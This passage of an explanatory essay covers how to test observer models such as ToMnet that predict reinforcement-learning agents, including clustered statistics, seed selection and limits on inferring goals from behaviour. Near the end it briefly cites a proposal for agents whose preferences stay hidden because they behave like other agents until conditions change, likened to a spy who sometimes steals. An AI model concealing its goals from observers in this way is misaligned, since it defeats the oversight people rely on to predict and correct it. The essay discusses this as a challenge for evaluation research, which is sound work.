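|---|---|---|
| Neither net | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Mental-state net only | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Character net only | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Both nets | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Both, character summaries shuffled | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| Both, mental-state summaries shuffled | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Both, all summaries shuffled | 1.99 | 2.02 |

The complete observer's loss is only 0.01 higher on unseen agents than on its training agents, which is good evidence that it does not depend on stored profiles of the training agents. The version with only the mental-state net may depend on such profiles, since its loss is 0.15 higher on unseen agents. It has no past episodes to go on, so it may have learned to recognise those agents from their first few moves.

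The unseen agents may have been slightly easier to predict, since the version with neither net also did a little better on them. The complete observer's loss is lower than that version's by 0.42 on seen agents and 0.39 on unseen ones, so it keeps about 93% of its advantage. On the other two targets, its loss was lower on unseen agents than on seen ones, at 0.14 versus 0.16 for the consumed object and 2.04 versus 2.16 for future occupancy. Unfamiliarity should not help, so these differences probably come from chance variation between the two groups of networks.

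The table has no error bars. Suppose the average loss varies between networks of the same species with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 30 networks in each group, the 95% interval for the gap of 0.01 would run from about −0.04 to 0.06. Treating all 120 agents in each group as independent would narrow the interval to about −0.015 to 0.035. Either way, the gap is small compared with the improvement of 0.39, but we can't conclude from the data that it is zero.

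Shuffling the summaries makes the observer's predictions worse, which shows that it uses them. With another agent's character summary, its loss on unseen agents is 1.69, higher than with no summary or with uninformed guessing (1.61). When the observer predicts which object an agent will consume, shuffling the character summaries raises its loss from 0.14 to 0.78, while shuffling the mental-state summaries raises it only to 0.23. The observer evidently relies on past episodes to predict the agent's choice of object.

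However, shuffling changes several things at once. Only nine of the 119 other agents in the test set share a given agent's species and preferred object, so a shuffled summary is usually wrong about the species, the preference or both, as well as the network's individual habits.

The copies allow a more precise control. Exchanging summaries only between copies of the same network changes the preference but keeps the species and habits right. Exchanging them between networks with the same species and preference would change only the individual habits. If this second exchange hardly raised the loss, the observer would be sorting agents into 12 types, three species with four preferences each, and predicting each type's typical behaviour. It would then predict seen and unseen agents equally well because it had never learned about individual networks. ToMnet did learn some distinctions within a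 species, such as the side on which an agent follows walls, but the published losses do not show how much these distinctions improved its forecasts.

### Keeping the best 20 of 33

All these agents came from the 20 networks with the highest average return among the 33 in each condition. If returns were normally distributed, this selection would raise the average return by about 0.6 standard deviations and reduce the spread by about a third. Habits associated with low returns, such as wandering or getting stuck, would also become rarer.

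*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) criticises reinforcement learning papers that report only the average of their best runs, and *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that choosing among seeds can bias results without researchers noticing. Both concern claims about how well a training method works. ToMnet's results describe an observer, so selecting good agents does not directly inflate them, but it does mean that they apply to the better 60% of training runs rather than to all of them.

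Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar problem in a study on predicting autism. The study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its results were probably too optimistic. The direction of the bias is less clear with agents, because a badly trained network might move erratically, which is hard to predict, or walk into a wall until time runs out, which is very easy to predict. Rabinowitz and colleagues selected the networks before dividing them into training and test sets, so both sets are equally narrow and comparing them can't reveal the bias.

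Testing the finished observer on the 13 rejected networks in each condition would show how much its accuracy depends on the selection, with no further agent training. The three species in the main experiment have 39 rejected networks in total, which become 156 agents after permuting.

### A worked protocol

Suppose researchers have trained 33 networks of one species from different seeds and want to know how well an observer predicts new ones.

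1. Give each training run an identifier, and attach it to everything that comes from that run, including permuted copies and versions saved earlier in training.
2. Assign the runs at random: 18 for training the observer, five for choosing its settings and ten for the final test. If the observer should learn only from competent agents, apply a minimum return to the 18 training runs. Keep all ten test runs, and report those below the minimum separately as well.
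3. Make four agents from each network by shifting the object channels. This gives 72, 20 and 40 agents.
4. Choose the observer's settings using only the 20 validation agents. With cross-validation, which rotates the validation group, keep all copies of a network in the same group. *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease Prediction* (2026) follows the same rule for artificial variants of patient records.
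5. Test the observer once, with equally many episodes for each of the 40 agents, and average the losses over the four copies of each network.

Suppose the ten network averages are 0.58, 0.63, 0.66, 0.69, 0.71, 0.74, 0.77, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88. Their mean is 0.73 and their standard deviation is 0.095, so the standard error is 0.095/√10 = 0.030. For ten values, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.26, so the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side of the mean, from 0.66 to 0.80.

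Suppose also that two copies of each network score 0.04 above its average and two score 0.04 below. Treating the 40 losses as independent would give a standard error of 0.016 and an interval from 0.70 to 0.76, less than half as wide. Researchers can estimate ρ from the same data with

ρ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

where B is m times the variance of the network averages and W is the average variance among the copies of one network. Here B is 0.0358 and W is 0.0021, so ρ is about 0.8 and the 40 agents are worth about 12.

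If networks have different numbers of copies or the score is more complicated than an average, researchers can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Each draw has to take a whole network with all its copies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does the same with groups of related questions. With only ten networks, the bootstrap's standard error is about 5% too small.

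Other methods are also unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual cluster-adjusted standard errors. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated clustered questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters was reliable at all sample sizes.

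To compare two observers, researchers should test both on the same agents and calculate the difference in loss for each network. Suppose the second observer's loss is 0.03 lower on average across ten networks, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.03. The 95% interval for the improvement is then roughly 0.01 to 0.05. This is clear evidence of an improvement, even though the intervals for the two observers' separate losses overlap almost completely.

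Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. In this example, researchers would report a loss of 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.80, for 40 agents from ten networks. The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test networks. An observer trained from another seed or on another 18 networks might score differently, so researchers should train several observers and report how much their scores vary.

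Comparing seen with unseen agents takes many more networks, because the two groups share no networks, so their losses can't be paired. If the average loss varies between networks as much as in this example, measuring the difference between the groups to within 0.02 would take about 170 networks in each group.

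## What kinds of unfamiliar agent and situation a test contains

The number of independent networks limits how precise a test score can be. Whether a good score generalises depends on how the test cases differ from the observer's training data. If ten new networks all prefer blue, see a 5 × 5 window and learned by the same algorithm as the training agents, predicting them well gives little reason to trust the observer's predictions about an agent with a wider view.

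### Seven ways a test case can be new

| What is new | Example in a gridworld | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | A familiar agent starts from another square of a familiar maze | The observer has learned this agent's habits in this maze |
| Environment | A familiar agent enters a maze with a new layout or a new rule | The observer can apply what it knows about an agent to other situations |
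| Seed | An agent comes from another training run with a familiar reward and design | The observer can predict a new member of a familiar type |
| Preference | An agent prefers pink, which no training agent did | The observer can infer a goal that it has never seen an agent pursue |
| Combination of preference and ability | An agent without memory prefers pink, but all the pink-preferring training agents had memory | The observer has learned about preference and ability separately |
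| Species | An agent has a field of view that no training agent had | The observer can infer an unfamiliar ability from behaviour |
| Method of construction | An observer trained on neural networks meets an agent that plans by value iteration | The observer's predictions do not depend on side effects of one method |

The table is ordered roughly from small changes to large ones, but difficulty varies within each row. ToMnet could hardly distinguish agents with a 7 × 7 view from agents with a 9 × 9 view by their past behaviour. An observer trained on the 9 × 9 agents would therefore probably predict 7 × 7 agents well, even though they are a new species. Blind agents would be much harder to predict. A new environment can also be harder than a new agent, as it was for the system in *Divergent Paths*.

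ToMnet's main test belongs in the third row. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the observer on agents with new seeds in new, randomly generated mazes, but the agents belonged to the same 12 types as the training agents (three species, each with four possible preferred objects). The observer had already trained on ten agents of each type. Its nearly equal losses on seen and unseen agents show that it can predict new members of familiar types, but not whether it can predict an agent with a fifth preference or a different kind of memory.

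Researchers could test some of the later rows with the networks they already have. To test a new preference, they could train the observer without any of the pink-preferring copies, which would leave 90 of the 120 training agents. ToMnet would probably fail this test, because it has a separate input layer for each object and would never have seen a sighted agent seek out pink.

A test of new combinations could leave out of training the pink-preferring agents without memory and the blue-preferring agents with memory. Training would still include both preferences and both species. ToMnet might pass such a test. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited how much information its character embedding could hold, two of the embedding's dimensions separated the species and two others separated the preferred objects. But that ToMnet had trained on all 12 types of agent, so it never had to predict a combination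 it had not seen.

The last row covers the problem ZSC-Eval warns about, where the same method produces both the training agents and the test agents. It also covers Brown and Young's tests on new kinds of training history, such as predicting two-stage agents from single-stage ones.

A test case can be new in several ways at once, which makes a failure hard to explain. If an observer fails on a planning agent that prefers pink in a larger maze, the cause could be the planning, the preference or the maze size. Testing each change separately, and then in pairs, would show which ones cause the failure.

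### Familiar agents in new environments

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested predictors on familiar agents in unfamiliar environments. They used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares and can get a box permanently stuck. They trained agents with four algorithms, using three seeds for each. They then trained separate predictors for each of the 12 agents and tested those predictors on held-out levels.

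One task was to predict the agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The other was to predict whether the agent would step on a certain blue square within five moves. The blue square had no effect on the game.

Unlike ToMnet, these predictors could receive information from inside the agent. MuZero, one of the four algorithms, plans by simulating possible futures in a world model, a network that has learned how the environment responds to actions. With 50,000 recorded steps for training, a predictor given only the current state and action got all five MuZero moves right 40% of the time. Also giving it the simulated future that MuZero had explored most raised this to 87%. If errors on the five moves were independent, these figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% accuracy per move.

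Two of the algorithms, DRC and IMPALA, do not plan with a world model. The activations of these agents' networks helped only moderately with predicting moves and did not help with the blue square. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agents may have ignored the square because it did not affect their reward.

The researchers also tried simulation with these agents. They trained a world model alongside each agent, ran the agent in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading MuZero's plans because the world model was nearly exact.

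The researchers then made accurate world models harder to learn. They used a much smaller network, replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displayed the agent up to one square from its true position. Accuracy at predicting moves generally fell more for simulation than for reading plans. This is probably because a poor world model shows the agent states unlike any it met in training, and the agent acts differently in them. Neither method was consistently better at predicting the blue square. The evidence for these harder conditions is thinner because it comes from only one agent per algorithm.

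A predictor that can simulate an agent by running its policy largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar agents. It doesn't need to have trained on similar agents, but it does need an accurate model of the new environment. A predictor that sees only behaviour has to generalise to both unfamiliar agents and new environments.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested such an observer, ToMnet, on a new kind of event, in which the other objects swapped places when an agent stepped onto the subgoal. If the swap happened outside the agent's view, its next move stayed the same, and it might still walk towards the place where it had last seen its favourite object. One version of ToMnet never saw a swap during training. Like the ordinary version, it still predicted that swaps near a test agent would change the agent's behaviour much more than distant ones.

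That result combines new seeds with a new event. The observer could have learned from ordinary episodes that agents respond mainly to what is close to them, which is enough to predict the effect of most swaps. Its predictions were imprecise at the edge of an agent's view, where even the ordinary version predicted some reaction to changes the agent couldn't see.

### Unfamiliar species and beliefs

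Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on an unfamiliar species only with their simplest agents, which ignore the maze. These agents either nearly always repeat one action or spread their choices more evenly. After seeing one action, observers trained on 1,000 agents from a single species made worse predictions about agents from another species.

The size of the effect can be calculated for an ideal Bayesian observer, which ToMnet approximated. The table gives the observer's average loss when predicting the next action after seeing one action.

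| Observer expects | Repetitive agents | Even agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive agents | 0.21 | 3.50 |
| Even agents | 1.40 | 1.60 |

Uninformed guessing gives 1.61. An observer that expects even agents still does better than guessing on repetitive ones. An observer that expects repetitive agents does far worse than guessing on even ones, because it gives 96% probability to a repeat that happens only a quarter of the time. A narrow training population can therefore be worse than none, since it can lead an observer to make wrong predictions with high confidence.

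Training on both species prevents this. Suppose half the training agents come from each species, and a new agent steps left. This first step gives no information about its species, because both are equally likely to step left first. A second step left raises the probability that the agent is repetitive to 79%, while a step up raises the probability that it belongs to the even species to 95%. After a few more steps, the observer predicts almost as well as one that knew the species from the start.

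Training on a mixture still doesn't prepare the observer for every species, such as agents that strictly alternate between left and right. After seeing such an agent go left, right, left and right, the ideal observer for the mixture concludes that the agent is even and gives left a probability of 0.26, although the agent is certain to go left. The observer counts actions and ignores their order, which was right for every agent in its training.

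Doering and colleagues tested an observer on unfamiliar beliefs as well as unfamiliar agents. Their simulated town has 24 places in six categories, such as food and study. All the places are open, but an agent may wrongly believe that some are closed. In each episode, the agent picks a category according to its preferences, chooses a place in that category that it believes is open, and walks there by a route close to the shortest. The researchers set the preferences and beliefs, so they know the right answers.

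The observer trained on eight sets of beliefs. In one, the agent believes that everything is open, and in the others it believes that three to five places are closed. Two more sets, with five closed places each, appeared only in testing. In one, the closed places are two study places and three exercise places, each of which was closed in some training set. In the other, they include one food place and one social place that were open in every training set. Doering and colleagues report results for the two sets together, so their results can't show whether new closures are harder than new combinations of familiar ones.

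The new agents had preferences drawn independently of those in training, so the test covers new preferences as well as new individuals. The table shows how often the observer and the Bayesian method predicted the right destination. The Bayesian method is given the agents' procedure for choosing routes.

| Agents | Beliefs | Observer, half the path | Observer, full path | Bayesian method, half the path |
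|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 36.3% | 55.6% | 34.8% |
| Familiar | Held out | 34.4% | 51.9% | 34.0% |
| New | Familiar | 36.1% | 56.9% | 40.4% |
| New | Held out | 38.0% | 55.9% | 39.8% |

The largest drop from familiar to held-out beliefs is 3.7 percentage points. Each row covers 480 episodes, so the standard error of a difference between two rows is about 3 points even if the episodes are independent. The episodes in each row come from only 15 agents, which makes the true uncertainty larger. The results are consistent with a small loss of accuracy or none.

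The observer may have kept its accuracy without inferring the new beliefs. Doering and colleagues also trained a version with no component for beliefs, and its accuracy on familiar beliefs was within one percentage point of the full observer's. Most places were open in every set, so an observer could do nearly as well from preferences and the path alone. Researchers could test whether the full observer inferred the unfamiliar beliefs by comparing the two versions only on episodes where the agent believes its favourite place is closed.

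False beliefs became easier to detect when they were more common. When Doering and colleagues added training sets with up to 12 closed places, the observer's F1 score for identifying closures rose from 0.39 to 0.52 (a score of 1 means it found every closure with no false alarms). The comparison is not quite fair because the test sets also contained more closures. Still, if a difference between agents rarely affects what they do, training does little to make an observer learn it.

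### The limit for an observer that sees only behaviour

Adding more agents, species and beliefs would make a test broader, but two agents could still act alike in everything an observer has seen and differ once conditions change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out when this is possible.

Their agent has a world model, here a set of beliefs about what causes what, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. Utility Y measures how good an outcome is, from 0 to 1. Bellot and colleagues make three main assumptions:

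- The agent is grounded. For every decision d, its model gives the same probabilities for what will happen as the environment where observers have watched it.
- Observers know these probabilities exactly, as if they had unlimited data, and they can see the utility.
- Both the agent and the observers know what changes in the new situation. In the simplest case, something sets a variable Z to a fixed value z.

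These assumptions favour the observer, but the agent's model can still contain beliefs that its behaviour has never revealed. Observers can rule out a decision if some other decision is better under every world model that fits the data. The agent is weakly predictable if they can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one.

Theorem 1 states exactly when observers can rule out a decision d*. Let c be what the agent sees before deciding. Three numbers from past behaviour matter for each decision d: p(d), the probability that the agent sees c and Z takes the value z by itself; u(d), the probability that Z takes another value; and m(d), the average utility when the agent saw c and Z was z. The lowest utility that the agent could expect from d in the new situation is

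L(d) = m(d) · p(d) / (p(d) + u(d))

and the highest it could expect from d* is

H(d*) = (m(d*) · p(d*) + u(d*)) / (p(d*) + u(d*))

Observers can rule out d* if and only if L(d) > H(d*) for some other decision d.

The term u covers the cases where Z had another value, so nobody saw what would have happened at z. L is calculated as if all of these cases would have turned out as badly as possible, and H as if they would have turned out as well as possible. If L for d is higher than H for d*, no world model that fits the data can make d* the better choice. If no decision has an L higher than the H for d*, at least one such model makes d* as good as any alternative.

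### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. A good outcome has utility 1 and a bad one has utility 0. Z is a patient's blood pressure, which has two levels. There are five equally common types of patient.

| Patient type | Z | Outcome of treatment 0 | Outcome of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
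| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system isn't given a patient's type, so it chooses the treatment with the better average result. This is treatment 1, which succeeds for three types, while treatment 0 succeeds for two.

Suppose that every patient takes a second drug that sets Z to 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. Treatment 1 works for both types, which adds 0.4 to its average utility, while treatment 0 works only for type 4, which adds 0.2. For the other 60% of patients, nobody has seen what either treatment does when Z is 1.

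If the system believes that treatment 1 would fail for all of these patients and treatment 0 would work for all of them, it expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 from treatment 0. Treatment 1 minus treatment 0 is then −0.4, its lowest possible value. With the opposite beliefs, the system expects 0.2 from treatment 0 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 from treatment 1, so the lowest possible value of treatment 0 minus treatment 1 is −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so observers can't rule out either treatment.

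A system that expects treatment 0 to be better and one that expects treatment 1 to be better would therefore have behaved identically until now. More patients of the same kind would not help, because the calculation already assumes that observers know every probability exactly.

The result would be different if Z were usually 1 anyway. Suppose Z were 1 for 90% of patients, with treatment 1 contributing 0.8 to the average and treatment 0 contributing 0.2. The worst case for treatment 1 would then be 0.8 against 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so observers could rule out treatment 0. Since there are only two treatments, the system would be strongly predictable.

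Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the system's beliefs can differ from the observed probabilities by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the system pursues its own notion of health, and we know only that it counts at least 90% of the truly good outcomes as good, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. This second case is similar to that of an agent whose measured preference differs from its trained reward. If we know that something about Z will change but not how, both bounds fall to −1, and past behaviour provides no information about the choice.

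Observers can tighten the bounds by watching the agent in several environments, for instance if the new situation fixes two variables and they have already seen the agent with one of them fixed. Knowing something about the causes at work can also tighten the bounds. An observer that could run the agent's policy in the new situation would not need the bounds.

### A matched pair in the gridworld

A demanding test should therefore include pairs of agents that behaved the same way in the past but act differently on the query, the new episode the observer has to predict. The two medical systems share a goal but have different beliefs. In a gridworld, it is easier to build two agents with the same beliefs but different goals.

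We can use the planning agents with four objects, which lose 0.01 for each move and have at most 31 steps. Agents A and B both value blue at 0.7, but A values green at 0.3 and B values pink at 0.3. Each agent values its other two objects at zero.

| Maze | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Past: blue is 12 steps away, green and pink are 2 steps away | Goes to blue (0.58 against 0.28 for green) | Goes to blue (0.58 against 0.28 for pink) |
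| Query: walls surround blue, green and pink are 4 steps away | Goes to green (0.26) | Goes to pink (0.26) |

Blue is worth 0.4 more than anything else, and the penalties for moving add up to at most 0.31. Both agents therefore go to blue whenever they can reach it in time. They follow the same policy in all such mazes, so an observer cannot tell them apart after any number of these episodes.

If the observer receives the same past episodes for A and B, it must make the same forecast for both. If A and B are equally common, the best forecast is 50% for green and 50% for pink, which has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. An observer that always gives green a probability of 95% has an average loss of 1.52. The pair tests whether the observer is uncertain when the past episodes don't show which agent it is observing.

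Researchers can then add one past episode in which blue was out of reach. If the agent went to green in that episode, the observer should predict green with high confidence. An observer that always answers 50:50 passes the first version of the test but fails this one.

A larger training population does not solve the first version. If half of the blue-preferring agents have green as their second choice and half have pink, 50:50 remains the best forecast however many agents there are. If 90% have green as their second choice, the observer should give green a probability of 90%. Its average loss on the query would then be 0.33 for new agents from that population, but 1.20 for balanced pairs. The first figure measures how well the observer has learned what is typical of the population, and the second measures its loss when that pattern no longer holds.

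Random sampling rarely produces such pairs in ToMnet's population of planning agents. With α = 0.01, only about one agent in twenty has a second choice worth at least 0.1 and a favourite worth at least 0.31 more than that, so researchers would have to set the rewards by hand.

With trained networks, researchers could copy a network that prefers blue and swap the copy's green and pink input channels. The copy still prefers blue, but any weaker preference for green becomes a preference for pink. The two agents' behaviour in the past episodes matches only approximately, since the network may react to green on its way to blue, so researchers should compare the agents' action probabilities in those episodes before using the pair.

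Pairs can also differ in ability. Suppose two agents with memory both prefer blue, but one sees three squares in each direction and the other sees four. When either agent steps on the subgoal, the blue object four squares to its left trades places with the pink object four squares to its right. The agent with the wider view should turn right, while the other continues left towards the place where it last saw blue.

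In *Isomorphic agents with different preferences* (2016), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed building limited agents that have different preferences but behave identically in a wide range of circumstances, though not in all of them, so that observers could not easily deduce their preferences. He asked for ideas, and one reader suggested a spy who works like an ordinary person but sometimes steals information.

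Some differences in preference never affect behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that remains however many environments an agent is observed in. An agent that always goes to blue may want blue and plan well, or it may want to avoid blue and plan as badly as possible. Both descriptions predict the same moves, so a prediction test can ignore the ambiguity unless researchers claim that the observer has discovered what the agent wants.

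### How often agents diverge in practice

Bellot and colleagues derive bounds for the worst case, which may be rare. In their medical example, the outcomes of two treatments are unknown for three types of patient, giving six unknown outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decided what the system believes about each outcome. Of the 64 possible combinations, 42 make treatment 1 better, 15 make the two treatments equal and only 7 make treatment 0 better. An observer that predicts treatment 1 would usually be right, although it could not prove the prediction.

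The bounds consider one agent alone and treat every world model that fits the data as equally possible. Real agents' beliefs are not random, and shared training may make the agents even more predictable. Rabinowitz and colleagues expected trained agents to share some patterns of behaviour as long as their tasks, structure and learning algorithms overlap. An observer that has watched many such agents after a change in conditions can learn what they usually do.

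*Is my result wrong*, an essay on inferring human preferences, suggests that humans predict each other well because their abilities to empathise and to predict evolved together. It adds that these abilities work only in typical situations and would start to fail with strange new beings such as AIs. An observer trained on one population may also start to fail when agents or situations differ from those it was trained on.

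Agents that share the same training can still diverge. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 100 agents trained on a red line split roughly evenly between choosing by shape and choosing by colour, so about half of the 4,950 possible pairs diverged. But their agents trained on a yellow line mostly made the same choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Researchers would therefore have to measure how often agents diverge for each change in conditions.
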